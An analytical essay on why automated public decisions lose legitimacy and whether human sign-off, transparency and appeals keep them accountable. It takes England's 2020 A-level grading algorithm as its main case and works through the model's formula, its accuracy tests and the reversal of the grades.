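# Why automated public decisions lose legitimacy, and whether human sign-off, transparency and appeals keep them accountable

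## Automated public decisions, legitimacy and accountability

Governments use statistical models, rules written into software and, more recently, general-purpose AI to make decisions about individuals, such as who qualifies for a benefit, which family a social worker visits and what grade a student leaves school with. On 13 August 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, issued results for A-levels, the school-leaving exams that universities use to select students. The exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. This lowered 39.1% of them, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Four days later, the regulator and the government reversed the decision. The government announced in *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) that each student would receive the higher of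 the teachers' grade and the model's.

The withdrawn grades had a respectable technical defence. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, Ofqual explained that it had tested several models on earlier years' data and kept the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups with protected characteristics. In a test on 2019 results, excluding schools with very few entries, the predictions fell within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The regulator judged this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, and it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. An error of one grade can still lose someone a university place, but the model did not fail by these measures. Yet by 17 August Ofqual's chair had apologised,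 writing in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that the approach had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence" (Taylor, 2020).

Why can a decision lose legitimacy even when its makers can defend it on technical grounds? And do the usual safeguards (human sign-off, transparency and a right of appeal) keep anyone accountable for it? The second question matters as much as the first because Ofqual had safeguards. It consulted on its method, used teachers' judgements and had an appeals process. When Gavin Williamson, then Education Secretary, abandoned the grades, he said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

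### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy is the quality of a decision that gives the people subject to it good reason to accept it. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this second, factual sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime was legitimate if its participants believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. In the first, normative sense, power is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe.

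People sometimes accept a decision without good reason, or reject one that is sound. In an invented example, a council uses software to rank families waiting for public housing. A coding error drops the points that the council's rules give to parents who share custody, but the letters look official and nobody complains. Those families accept their place in the queue without good reason, since the ranking breaks the rules. The council later fixes the error, an official checks the new list against the published rules, and anyone who objects can go to a tribunal. But a rumour has spread that the program favours newcomers, and half the applicants reject the list even though it is now sound.

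Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers disagree about how much. John Rawls thought legitimacy was the weaker requirement, so an institution can be legitimate and unjust, but never just and illegitimate. Philip Pettit allows both combinations, because a state may impose a just order in the wrong way. For example, a student may have reason to accept a harsh mark from a properly run exam. On Pettit's view, but not on Rawls's, a correct grade can also be illegitimate if nobody was entitled to use the method that produced it.

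In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions repeatedly confuse legitimacy with other things. Some equate it with public acceptance, and others with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. For Stone and Mittelstadt, legitimacy is the narrower, prior question of what entitles some people to hold this power over others. They also give reasons to expect beliefs about legitimacy to diverge from the facts more than usual where computers are involved. People stop re-examining a system once daily life depends on it, calculation looks objective, and outsiders often cannot inspect software owned by a private firm.

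All of these push people towards too much acceptance, but the students of 2020 rejected their grades within days. The first of them may help to explain that too. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), a review by the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, points out that statistical evidence helps to set grade boundaries in every normal year. Most people don't understand how, but the process is old and they trust it. The 2020 method was new, and people may have thought it was entirely machine-led.

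The same review found that England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used four different models and that all four had failed to command public confidence. It advised ministers who commission a model to ask whether the public would accept its results even if they were "right". These findings concern perceived legitimacy and cannot settle whether the students had good reason to reject their grades, though public anger is some evidence that they had. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that belief can serve as a rough guide to legitimacy. The political theorist David Beetham ties belief and legitimacy more closely, holding that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of what people believe. But belief can mislead, as it did with the housing list, and most of the argument about August 2020 is over what, if anything, the students were right about.

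### Accountability

A public body is accountable for a decision if an identifiable person or body must explain it, answer questions about it, and either face consequences or put it right. This follows the standard account in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which an actor, such as an official or agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The forum can question and judge the actor, who may face consequences.

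Scholars dispute whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it, arguing that this possibility separates being answerable from volunteering information, even if consequences do not follow in every case. He interprets "consequences" broadly, to include the redress that ombudsmen in many countries often secure despite having no power to punish anyone.

Neither transparency nor consultation meets this test. Transparency is a precondition of accountability, but publishing a document obliges nobody in particular to read it, question it or pass judgement. Consultation comes before the decision, and it too lacks judgement and consequences. So neither Ofqual's consultation nor its long technical report amounted to accountability in Bovens's sense. Ofqual's appearance before the House of Commons Education Committee came closer. Tes (2020), an education news outlet,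 reported that the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, said the hearings had raised "serious doubts about the independence, accountability and transparency of Ofqual".

Automation makes the first element, an identifiable actor, harder to establish. If a computer system produces a wrong refusal, the fault might lie with the official who relied on it, the agency that installed it or the company that built it, and each can blame the others.

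### Automated decisions and the systems behind them

A decision about a person is automated when a rule, statistical model or AI system determines its content, even if someone approves it. Decision support is output that an official should weigh before deciding. The same program can provide either. For example, a risk score is decision support if staff question it, but it becomes the decision if they just copy it onto the form.

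Definitions differ in how much human involvement they allow. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) counts as automated decision-making any process in which automated output informs a human decision, even in part. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies its stricter rules only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", a token human approval might be enough to exempt a decision from those rules.

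For most students, Ofqual's 2020 grades were automated decisions, even though they used teachers' judgements as inputs. The day before results, the regulator stressed in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, either wholly or in combination with statistics. Teachers had indeed ranked their students in each subject. But except in small groups, where teachers' proposed grades carried more weight, a model predicted how many of each grade a school would get, and the ranking only determined which students got them. Hardly anyone reviewed individual results before they went out.

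The kind of system also matters, because different kinds go wrong in different ways. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by what each makes possible for officials and citizens. These classes fall into three broader groups.

In fixed-rule systems, people write the criteria and software applies them. Benefit eligibility platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS work this way. They do not learn from data, and their failures have typically come from rules that programmers coded wrongly or from policy whose meaning changed when it was translated into code. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, adds that when a policy is vague, programmers fill the gaps and so make policy without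 the authority to do so. Fixed rules also cannot account for anything the form leaves out. In one American system for allocating home carers, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the form did not capture that the person was an amputee.

Statistical prediction systems derive their rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each recorded fact a weight and converts the sum of the weights into an estimated probability. Its designers derived the weights from old child-welfare records. An auditor can read those weights, but even experts may be unable to interpret more complex models, such as neural networks. The 2020 grading model also used statistical prediction, since it forecast a school's results from its earlier ones.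 In all such systems, other people's records help determine what happens to a person.

General-purpose AI models learn from very broad data and then take on particular tasks through instructions in ordinary language. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on models from outside suppliers, was meant to help business owners with local regulations but gave them false information, for example that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. MyCity only gave advice, so it is only loosely comparable to a benefits platform. But the city was still answerable for a model that it had not trained and, in the judgement of Rystrøm and colleagues, had not tested enough for the job. They also see a problem for accountability in that such a model can produce a fluent explanation of its output that does not reflect how it reached it. The same technology now extends to agents, which take a series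 of steps on their own, and to systems that read a whole case file and draft or take the decision.

### Why public decisions are different

Someone whom one bank refuses can try another. A student in England in 2020 could not take a cancelled exam to a rival regulator. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman to explain why this matters. Government has a monopoly over many decisions that shape people's lives, and for that reason the law often requires it to have a rational basis for how it makes them. Companies are mostly free to decide badly, and in theory competitors will punish them for it. (The chapter does not let them off altogether. An employer who hired by tossing a coin would still show contempt for the applicants.)

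Creel and Hellman distinguish two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be inconsistent, so that similar cases come out differently depending on the day or the caseworker. It can also be baseless, as when a coach picks the running team by the colour of their shoes, even if he always follows that rule. Software is good at making decisions consistent, but it doesn't fix a baseless rule and can quickly apply one to everyone in the country.

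A public body also acts under law. In England, courts can review its decisions, and Cobbe and colleagues stress that administrative law covers the whole process, from the steps before a decision to its effects. In most democracies, a public body also owes reasons for decisions of any consequence. Katherine Strandburg, another legal scholar, argues that the law demands reasons from officials precisely because human minds are themselves opaque and prone to bias and error. If so, a model's opacity is no excuse for dropping the demand. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, goes further, arguing that the powerful owe explanations to citizens at large as well as to the person affected.

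### The positions in dispute

Lazar also gives three useful tests for sorting complaints about power. Those who hold power must use it for the right ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. Three of the four competing explanations for what went wrong in August 2020 and in failed benefit systems elsewhere correspond roughly to these tests.

The first explanation is that Ofqual's algorithm got too many grades wrong, and that a sufficiently better model would have survived. Statisticians had doubts early, and the Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote the day after results to ask for a formal review of the models. The second explanation is that the aim was wrong, so no gain in accuracy could have rescued the algorithm. Ofqual's own former chair, Taylor (2021), argues in *Is the algorithm working for us?* that the algorithm did what it was designed to do, but that this was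 unfair. The third is that Ofqual was not open enough, disclosing too little of the method and its limits in advance and doing too little to test how people would take the results. The fourth is that Ofqual lacked legal authority, since a public body that exceeds its powers acts illegitimately, however accurate its calculations are.

These can all be true at once, but they require different remedies. A government that chooses the wrong one will spend money on a better model when it needed a different aim or an Act of Parliament.

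The rival views on accountability differ over who should be Bovens's actor and who should be his forum. The first is that each decision needs a human official who reads the output, can depart from it and answers for the result. Such an official might have noticed the amputee. The second is that the people affected should check decisions themselves, with disclosure, reasons and a right of appeal, because they know their own case best and have the most to lose. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that it is fair to expect them to study how a model works, because they seldom have a choice about being subject to it. The third is that control has to fall on the institution that chose the system, through prior approval, audit and the power to shut the system down. Cobbe and colleagues support this view when they argue that the trouble often starts outside the model, in its purpose or the assumptions behind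 it, where someone reviewing or appealing a single case is unlikely to look.

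## How England's 2020 exam grades were calculated and withdrawn

The decisions behind the 2020 grades began in March, five months before students got their results. Neither the Department for Education nor Ofqual had a plan for losing a whole exam season, which that year meant about 719,000 A-level grades and 5.2 million GCSEs (the exams students sit at 16). Their plans covered smaller problems, such as a flooded school or a leaked paper, according to Oldroyd (2025), *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, evidence to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic.

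### From cancelled exams to a ministerial direction

On 16 March 2020, officials told Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, that he could run the exams as planned, delay them until September, or cancel them and have teachers propose grades. Exam boards would then moderate those grades, or adjust them to a common standard. The officials advised him to keep planning for exams, and warned that moderation would probably lower teachers' predictions and might meet "a high level of challenge". In evidence for the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Julie Swan, an Ofqual director, said Ofqual had told ministers the same day that it would be "challenging, if not impossible" to moderate teachers' estimates in a way that was fair to every student. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, said it had preferred socially distanced exams,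 then delayed exams, and calculated grades only if both were ruled out. Ofqual had also raised the idea of a teacher's certificate that would not be presented as an exam grade.

Williamson met Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, on 17 March, and after that meeting delaying the exams was no longer an option. At a meeting the next morning, ministers agreed to close schools to most pupils but put off the question of exams. At 11.48 am, the Cabinet Office was still asking for wording that would avoid answering it. By 2.35 pm, officials had circulated a note of a meeting at which Williamson told Collier that the exams would not happen. The department has found no record of exactly how the decision was made in the hours between, and Oldroyd says that, as far as the department knows, it did not follow from its own officials' advice. The government's emergency committee approved the cancellation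 at 4 pm, and Williamson announced it at about 5.

Officials outlined the replacement in little more than another day. On 19 March, they sent Downing Street a paper proposing that schools submit a grade for every student in every subject, along with a rank order, and that exam boards then adjust the grades statistically. The ranking relied on the assumption that teachers could tell which of two students was stronger even if they could not say what grade either deserved. In support, the paper cited research that found a correlation of between 0.7 and 0.8 between predicted and actual grades. That correlation is fairly strong, but students ranked next to each other could still easily be in the wrong order, and the final design would make grades depend heavily on that order. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, approved the approach late that evening.

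Ofqual is independent of ministers and answers to Parliament, but by law it must have regard to any government policy that the Education Secretary sets out in a published direction. Its statutory objectives include keeping the standard of qualifications consistent from year to year and promoting public confidence in them. Collier had advised that calculated grades would "cut across" these objectives, so officials told Williamson that he would need to issue a direction.

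In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, signed on 31 March, Williamson (2020) asked for results based on schools' judgements and other evidence, standardised across schools. Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Students were to be able to appeal only on whether the process had used the right data and followed its own rules, and to have a chance to sit an exam once schools reopened. The distribution requirement mattered most, because it roughly fixed the national number of each grade before teachers had proposed any.

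Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual could refuse a ministerial direction only if it directly contradicted Ofqual's statutory duties. One of those duties concerned public confidence, and Ofqual had said from the start that confidence would be very hard to win. Taylor nonetheless thought that ignoring the minister because the public might never trust the result would have overstepped an independent regulator's role. That is a defensible view of who should settle policy in a democracy, but it left the public confidence duty with little force at the one point when it might have stopped the scheme.

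Ofqual was responsible for the design, within the limits of the direction. When the committee's chair, Robert Halfon, suggested to Taylor that Ofqual alone had made the decisions on the algorithm, Taylor agreed. He later described the work as "continuous collaboration", overseen by a board that included the department and the exam boards. Ofqual also met the schools minister every week. The exam boards handled the data under Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020), binding rules that required them, for example, to combine their records of past students in a single national dataset.

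Ofqual consulted on its principles in April, and 89% of respondents agreed with its proposed aims for the model (Ofqual, 2020). It then made two decisions that would matter in August: the model would give more weight to a school's past results in a subject than to the grades the school submitted, and it would make no allowance for schools whose results had been improving.

### Why Ofqual standardised the grades

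In an ordinary year, exam boards also use statistics to help decide how many marks a grade requires. After examiners have marked students' scripts, the boards start from a national prediction of how that year's students should do, given their earlier exam results, and also consider senior examiners' judgements of students' work. Ofqual (2025), in its evidence to the pandemic inquiry, likened the standard to the height of a hurdle, which should stay the same however many people clear it. Statistics help to set this standard for the whole country, but each student's own scripts determine whether they meet it, and in 2020 there were no scripts.

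By about 12 June, Ofqual instead had centre assessment grades (CAGs), the grades that schools and colleges judged their students would most likely have achieved in the exams. They were far higher than recent results. In 2019, 7.7% of A-level entries had earned an A*, the top grade, and the CAGs would have raised that to 13.9%. The share at A or above would have risen from 25.2% to 37.7%, and at B or above from 51.1% to 64.9%. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by only one percentage point. In its technical report on the grades, Ofqual attributed the rise partly to schools that believed the 2020 students were better (some of them rightly) and partly to a wish to give students the benefit of the doubt.

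The rise alone would have made 2020's grades seem less impressive than those of other years and complicated university admissions, but this might have been tolerable in a pandemic because everyone would have known the reason. Schools' uneven generosity was a harder problem. According to Oldroyd, Ofqual examined the CAGs in July and found "no evidence of consistency of approach". Some schools whose results had always run from A* down to E had submitted nothing below an A. Students whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly would have been competing for university places against students whose teachers had not.

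Standardising also seemed fairer between groups. In March, officials worried less about a statistical model than about teachers, whose predictions might be unfair to disadvantaged students and some ethnic minorities. People concerned about fairness therefore had a good case for some adjustment, but it was a case for comparing schools with one another and did not show that the result would be accurate enough for a particular student. Williamson's department had accepted from the beginning that a calculated grade "could never be completely fair for everybody".

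Ofqual acknowledged in its evidence to the inquiry that its two main objectives can conflict, because keeping standards level sometimes produces results the public finds unpalatable. It said its role in such cases is to explain the results and why standards matter, which it had four days to do in August 2020.

### How the Direct Centre Performance model worked

Ofqual called the method it chose the Direct Centre Performance (DCP) model, a "centre" being a school or college that enters students for exams. The formula it used to predict a school's results in a subject is short:

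P = c + r(q − p)

The calculation ran separately for every grade, and every percentage in it is cumulative. At grade B, for example, it concerns the share of students who get a B or better. Ofqual worked through an example of a school with 35 students taking a subject in 2020, and these are its figures for grade B:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of the school's past students who got a B or better | 42.7% |
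| p | Share of those past students who would have done so if they had performed as students with similar GCSEs did nationally | 38.3% |
| q | The same national expectation, for the 2020 students | 43.7% |
| r | Proportion of students with usable GCSE records, taking the lower of the past and 2020 figures | 0.89 |
| P | Predicted share of the 2020 students with a B or better | 47.5% |

The first step was to find c. From 2017 to 2019, 38 of the school's 89 students in the subject earned a B or better, which is 42.7%.

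Using past results alone would be unfair to a year group stronger than earlier ones, so the next three steps measured how the year groups differed. Ofqual sorted students across the country into ten bands by their average GCSE result and calculated how each band had gone on to perform in the subject. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 94.5% of students in the top band got a B or better, against 4.1% in the bottom band. Applying those national rates to the school's past students gave a predicted result, p, and applying them to its 2020 students gave q. In this example, q was 5.4 percentage points higher than p because the 2020 students had better GCSEs.

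Some students had no usable GCSE record. They might be older than usual, or the exam boards might have failed to match them to their earlier results. Step five therefore multiplied the adjustment by r, the proportion of students with a record among either current or past students, whichever was lower. In the example, r was 0.89, because 31 of the 35 current students had a record and the proportion among past students was higher. If nobody at a school had a record, r would be zero and the school would be given its past results again.

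Step six put the pieces together:

42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

The formula uses only the difference between q and p, which worked in the school's favour. Among its past students, 42.7% had got a B or better, compared with the 38.3% implied by their GCSEs and the national pattern. The prediction for 2020 kept that advantage. But if a school had recently started to teach the subject better, the formula would not reflect the change unless its students had also arrived with better GCSEs.

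Step seven combined the prediction with the teachers' rank order. The model had predicted that 47.5% of the 35 students would get a B or better, which is 16.6 students, rounded to 17. The student ranked 18th therefore got a C. Even if the teachers had proposed a B for that student, it made no difference in a class of this size. The rest of the grades were assigned in the same way. The student ranked last got a U, a fail, without having sat the exam, because four of the school's 89 past students had got a U and the model predicted that about 3% of the 2020 students would too.

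These grades were still provisional. If every school's predictions had been allowed to stand, national results in a subject could have drifted too high or too low, so Ofqual needed a way to pick out the students closest to a boundary. Step eight gave everyone an artificial mark, on a scale where a B began at 400, an A at 500 and so on:

X = 100 × (k + (Pₖ − (rank − 0.5)/n) / (Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁))

Here k is the number of the student's provisional grade, from 0 for a U to 6 for an A*, and n is the number of students the school entered. Pₖ is the predicted share getting that grade or better, and Pₖ₊₁ is the same share for the next grade up. The formula spreads the students within each grade evenly, in rank order, between one grade boundary and the next. In the example, the student ranked 17th comes out at about 401, barely inside a B, and the student ranked 18th at about 392, near the top of the Cs.

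In the ninth step, the exam boards moved the grade boundaries, setting a single national cut-off for each grade at the point where results across the country came closest to the national prediction for the subject. If the cut-off for a B rose from 400 to 403, the 17th student would drop to a C. If it fell to 390, the 18th would gain a B. Either change would come from the balance of predictions at other schools, not from anything the student, the teachers or the school had done.

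In a class of this size, a student's own work affected only their place in the rank order. It could move them up or down the list but could not add another B to the class's results. Even the students' GCSEs entered the calculation only as part of their group's average. The ranking also did not record how far apart students were, so the model could not take into account whether the 17th and 18th students were almost impossible to separate or had an obvious gulf between them.

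### The exception for small entries

A prediction based on three or four past students is close to worthless, so Ofqual relied on the CAGs where numbers were small. Its measure of "small" combined the school's 2020 entry in the subject with its past entries, through a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

In this formula, n₁ is the number of students in 2020 and n₂ is the total number in the past data. If H was below 5, the school's students received their CAGs. If it was above 15, the model alone set the grade distribution. If it was between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the CAGs with the model's results, giving the CAGs a weight of (15 − H)/10 and the model the rest. Ofqual treated H as zero for a school with no past entries in the subject, so its students kept their CAGs.

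In an invented class of eight at a school with 24 past entries, H is 12, so the CAGs count for 30% and the model for 70%. Because past entries raised H, the exception left out some classes under 15, although politicians at the time talked as if it covered them all. A school that had consistently entered ten students a year would have had an H of exactly 15 and got nothing from the exception. For a school with steady numbers, CAGs alone applied up to roughly three students a year, and blending ended at roughly ten.

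The rule was statistically sensible, and Ofqual knew it would be generous because it expected the CAGs in small classes to be too high, as they were everywhere. It could have offset this by marking down students in large classes, but decided that this would be worse, since those students would have lost out because of other schools' optimism. In simulations using 2019 entries that assumed fairly inflated CAGs, the thresholds Ofqual chose raised the national share of grades at A or above by 0.89 percentage points.

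Subjects varied widely around that average. In psychology, the model alone determined grades at 71% of schools and colleges. In German the figure was 2%, because few places teach it to more than a handful of students, and at 70% of the schools and colleges that taught it, students received their CAGs unchanged. The share of students graded A or above rose from the previous year by 13.3 percentage points in German and 0.5 in psychology. Two students at the same college could therefore have had their teachers' judgement accepted in one subject and overridden in another only because the classes differed in size. Small classes were also more common in private schools, and Taylor conceded to MPs that the exception had given those schools an advantage.

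### Results and withdrawal

Those involved had been warned of the reaction. Swan told the House of Commons Education Committee that a paper for ministers on 1 May had raised the risk of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades. A briefing for Downing Street on 7 August described the risk to students whose performance differed from their school's usual results. The original plan was that these students could sit an exam in the autumn, with universities perhaps holding their places until January. Taylor said this was no longer realistic by July, because schools had not reopened and universities had made no arrangements for late entry.

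Then Scotland, which had issued its results first, abandoned its own adjusted grades after a public outcry. Williamson responded on the eve of results day by adding a ground of appeal to England's scheme. *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* (Williamson, 2020) directed Ofqual to let schools appeal for any student whose calculated grade was lower than their grade in a valid mock, a practice exam set by the school. Students could also accept the calculated grade or sit an exam in the autumn, and Williamson called the three options a "triple lock". Ofqual had advised that it could not be confident of making the idea work.

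Results came out the same day. Ofqual had lowered 35.6% of CAGs by one grade, 3.3% by two grades and 0.2% by three or more. The last two groups together amounted to about 25,000 grades. Another 2.2% of CAGs went up, almost all by one grade, and 58.7% did not change. In larger classes, an unchanged grade meant only that the model had happened to produce the same grade as the school. National results were still slightly better than the year before, with 27.6% of grades at A or above compared with 25.2% in 2019.

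Most of what is known about the following weekend comes from Taylor's evidence to MPs, so it reflects Ofqual's side. Ofqual had to define a valid mock, which proved difficult because few students had sat a complete set of papers under exam conditions. Headteachers had also already signed a declaration that each CAG was the student's most likely grade, taking mock results into account. If a school then used a mock to claim a grade above the CAG, its head would be contradicting that declaration. Ofqual therefore wrote criteria that kept mock appeals consistent with the CAGs, and according to Taylor, both the department and Williamson's office agreed to them.

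Ofqual published the criteria at about 3 pm on Saturday 15 August. Four or five hours later, Williamson phoned Collier to say the criteria did not match government policy. She told him the board had made the decision and she could not reverse it. He then phoned Taylor and asked for the board to reconsider. The board met at around ten that night, and Ofqual took the criteria down.

By then the board thought events were "rapidly getting out of control". It expected that using mock results would have much the same effect as abandoning the model, since perhaps 85% or 90% of candidates would end up with the equivalent of their CAG. A small number would miss out because they had no suitable mock. Appeals would also take too long for students who needed to secure university places. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided that awarding the CAGs was the only orderly solution. Taylor said that Williamson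 had accepted this by the end of the day. The government announced the decision on Monday 17 August and let students keep the model's grade where it was higher.

Wales and Northern Ireland also went back to school-submitted grades, as Scotland had already done. Taylor told MPs that Scotland had given teachers' grades more weight than England had, but that people there had found the results just as hard to accept. This counts against the idea that a somewhat different balance between the model and the CAGs would have made the grades acceptable, though a comparison of two countries in one month cannot settle the matter.

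Responsibility for the reversal, like responsibility for the cancellation, soon became hard to assign. On 19 August, the department issued a statement implying that Ofqual had made the decision, one "that the Department agreed with". By the time Ofqual's leaders appeared before MPs on 2 September, Dame Glenys Stacey had taken over as acting chief regulator. The leaders' written statement said in essence that Ofqual had done what ministers asked and that the public would not accept the outcome. Halfon summed it up as "Not me, guv". Taylor replied that Ofqual fully accepted its share of responsibility, and apologised again. But each party could point to steps that others had taken. Ministers had cancelled the exams and asked for a familiar spread of grades, Ofqual had designed the model, the exam boards had run it, and schools had supplied the rankings.

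Sir Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, told the pandemic inquiry in October 2025 that he had warned Williamson that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying to do so would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late to do anything about it. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this, Tes reported, and blamed "groupthink" across the UK in favour of a standardised system. Johnson, who had approved the approach the day after the exams were cancelled, said the algorithm had not worked, the BBC reported.

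## The view that the grades were too inaccurate

Coles's claim that nobody could model the grades accurately was partly testable. In the spring of 2020, Ofqual ran a model on an earlier year and compared its output with that year's exam results. Ofqual based its technical defence on those tests. The dispute is mostly over how closely the tests resembled what happened in 2020 and whether the error rate was tolerable.

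### The tests on 2019 results

Ofqual and the exam boards used each of 11 models to predict every student's 2019 grade in a subject from earlier years' data. Three were versions of the DCP model. The other eight used regression, a method of fitting a formula to past cases, to estimate students' marks or grades from their previous results. All 11 assigned grades by rank order. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks.

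The main measure was how often the predicted grade matched the real one exactly. In the four A-level subjects that Ofqual used to compare the models, the results were:

| Subject | Model Ofqual chose | Best of the 11 | Worst of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.7% | 66.4% | 38.0% |
| French | 50.0% | 52.2% | 36.0% |
| Drama | 52.9% | 54.0% | 36.0% |
| Religious studies | 56.7% | 58.4% | 33.0% |

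A close variant of the chosen model put less weight on a school's past results when few students had produced them, and it did slightly better in all four subjects and in the four GCSE subjects Ofqual compared. Ofqual chose the simpler version because its errors were less closely related to the social make-up of schools. The DCP method was also easier than regression for four exam boards to run identically. Those are respectable reasons, and even the best alternative would have got only about two more grades in every hundred right. A much more accurate model would have required information that none of the 11 used.

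Ofqual then ran the chosen model on 55 A-level subjects. Exact matches ranged from 67.9% in history to 26.7% in Italian. Weighted by the number of students in each subject, the average is about 61%. Most of the remaining predictions were one grade out, and about 3% of the total were out by two or more. (The 39% that were wrong should not be confused with the 39.1% of CAGs that Ofqual lowered in 2020. A lowered grade could be right, and an unchanged one wrong.)

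Ofqual's better-known figure is that 51 of the 55 subjects were more than 90% accurate to within one grade, but it leaves out schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject. With every school included, the number falls to 41. Ofqual excluded these schools because small classes would get special treatment in 2020, but the model could still have largely determined the grades at some of them. For example, a school that entered nine students every year would be left out of the test, even though the small-entry rule would have given the model 85% of the weight in its grades. On the other hand, the 61% average includes tiny classes whose students would have received their CAGs instead of grades from the model.

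### Uncertain rankings and changeable schools

Ofqual tested the models using rank orders from the 2019 exam itself, so each school's students were already in the correct order and the models had to predict only where one grade ended and the next began. The chosen model still got about four grades in ten wrong. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, whose mistakes would have added to the error by an amount the tests could not measure. Ofqual acknowledged that the model's accuracy was broadly comparable to a normal year's "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

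The Royal Statistical Society had been asking about this since April. It was particularly concerned about students in the middle of a ranking, where a single place could separate a B from a C. After results day, the society complained that Ofqual had treated the rankings "as sacrosanct, with no measurement error".

Ofqual answered that teachers rank students better than they grade them, which the scheme had assumed from the start. This is a good reason to trust rankings more than CAGs, but it does not justify treating rankings as free of error.

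The society also doubted that schools' results were stable enough for Ofqual to use them as it did. Ofqual had found that three years of past results predicted A-level grades better than one. But its analysis of GCSE English language found that schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did. Ofqual found this reassuring, because a model that changes results less is also less likely to widen gaps between social groups. However, such a model could also give students grades that were too low if their school was about to have an unusually good year.

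The society wanted more weight on each student's own record and some allowance for uncertainty, even if this made national results rise more. Ofqual had considered and rejected predicting grades student by student. The correlation between earlier results and A-level grades is typically between 0.57 and 0.71, so earlier results account for only a third to a half of the variation. Ofqual argued that such predictions would override teachers' rankings with weaker evidence, in a way that people might consider "akin to profiling".

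That is a strong argument against grading people on their GCSEs alone, but the society had not proposed doing so. Ofqual had intermediate options, such as giving the higher grade to anyone whose rank put them close to a boundary. That would have raised national results and conflicted with Williamson's direction. The disagreement was therefore partly about how much grade inflation ministers would accept, rather than purely technical.

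### Three grades and the comparison with marking

Most A-level students take three subjects. If each grade has a 60% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or about 22%. Ofqual's figures for biology, chemistry and maths give 25% for a student taking all three. Independence is a simplification, because a school may be improving in several subjects at once. If errors cluster like that, more students get three correct grades and more get several wrong ones. Some of the errors would have been in the student's favour.

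Ordinary exams have a similar accuracy problem, which makes the 22% figure less disastrous than it sounds. Ofqual published research in 2018 on how often examiners' marking leads to the same grade a senior examiner would have given, and the model's exact-match rates fell in a similar range. Ian Mearns, an MP on the House of Commons Education Committee, had seen a suggestion that re-marking every script could raise as many as a quarter of grades. Taylor answered that the errors run in both directions. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research, said her team had taken "some comfort" from the comparison with exam marking. That comparison is the best argument Ofqual had. The public accepts exam results every summer, though few people have worked out how many students get three grades that a senior examiner would confirm.

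However, the two rates measure different things. The marking research compares two judgements of the same script, while the model had no script and its score leaves out any mistakes in teachers' rankings, so the comparison overstates the model's accuracy. It also overstates the accuracy of exams, because it ignores the luck of which questions come up, which Ofqual rightly counted as a source of uncertainty in any year. Nobody has a figure for either method that includes every source of error. The tests support only the conclusion that the model may have been less reliable than exams, and that exams are less reliable than most people suppose.

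### Strong students in weak schools

Much of the model's error was unpredictable, but Ofqual knew in advance that it was likely to misgrade exceptional students at schools with few top grades in the past. For example, a class of 30 might be at a school where nobody has earned an A* in the subject for three years, and be like the earlier classes except for one brilliant student, whose GCSEs are in the top tenth nationally. If 40% of students in that top tenth go on to get an A*, the model adds 0.4 of an A* to the school's prediction, which rounds to zero. The student comes first in the class but gets an A, unless the national boundary moves. The calculation could not distinguish an exceptional student from an average member of the top tenth.

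Ofqual looked for such students before results day. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) identifies the outliers of most interest as "extremely able students attending centres with more average intakes". Any gap, however small, between these students' CAGs and their calculated grades was a warning sign.

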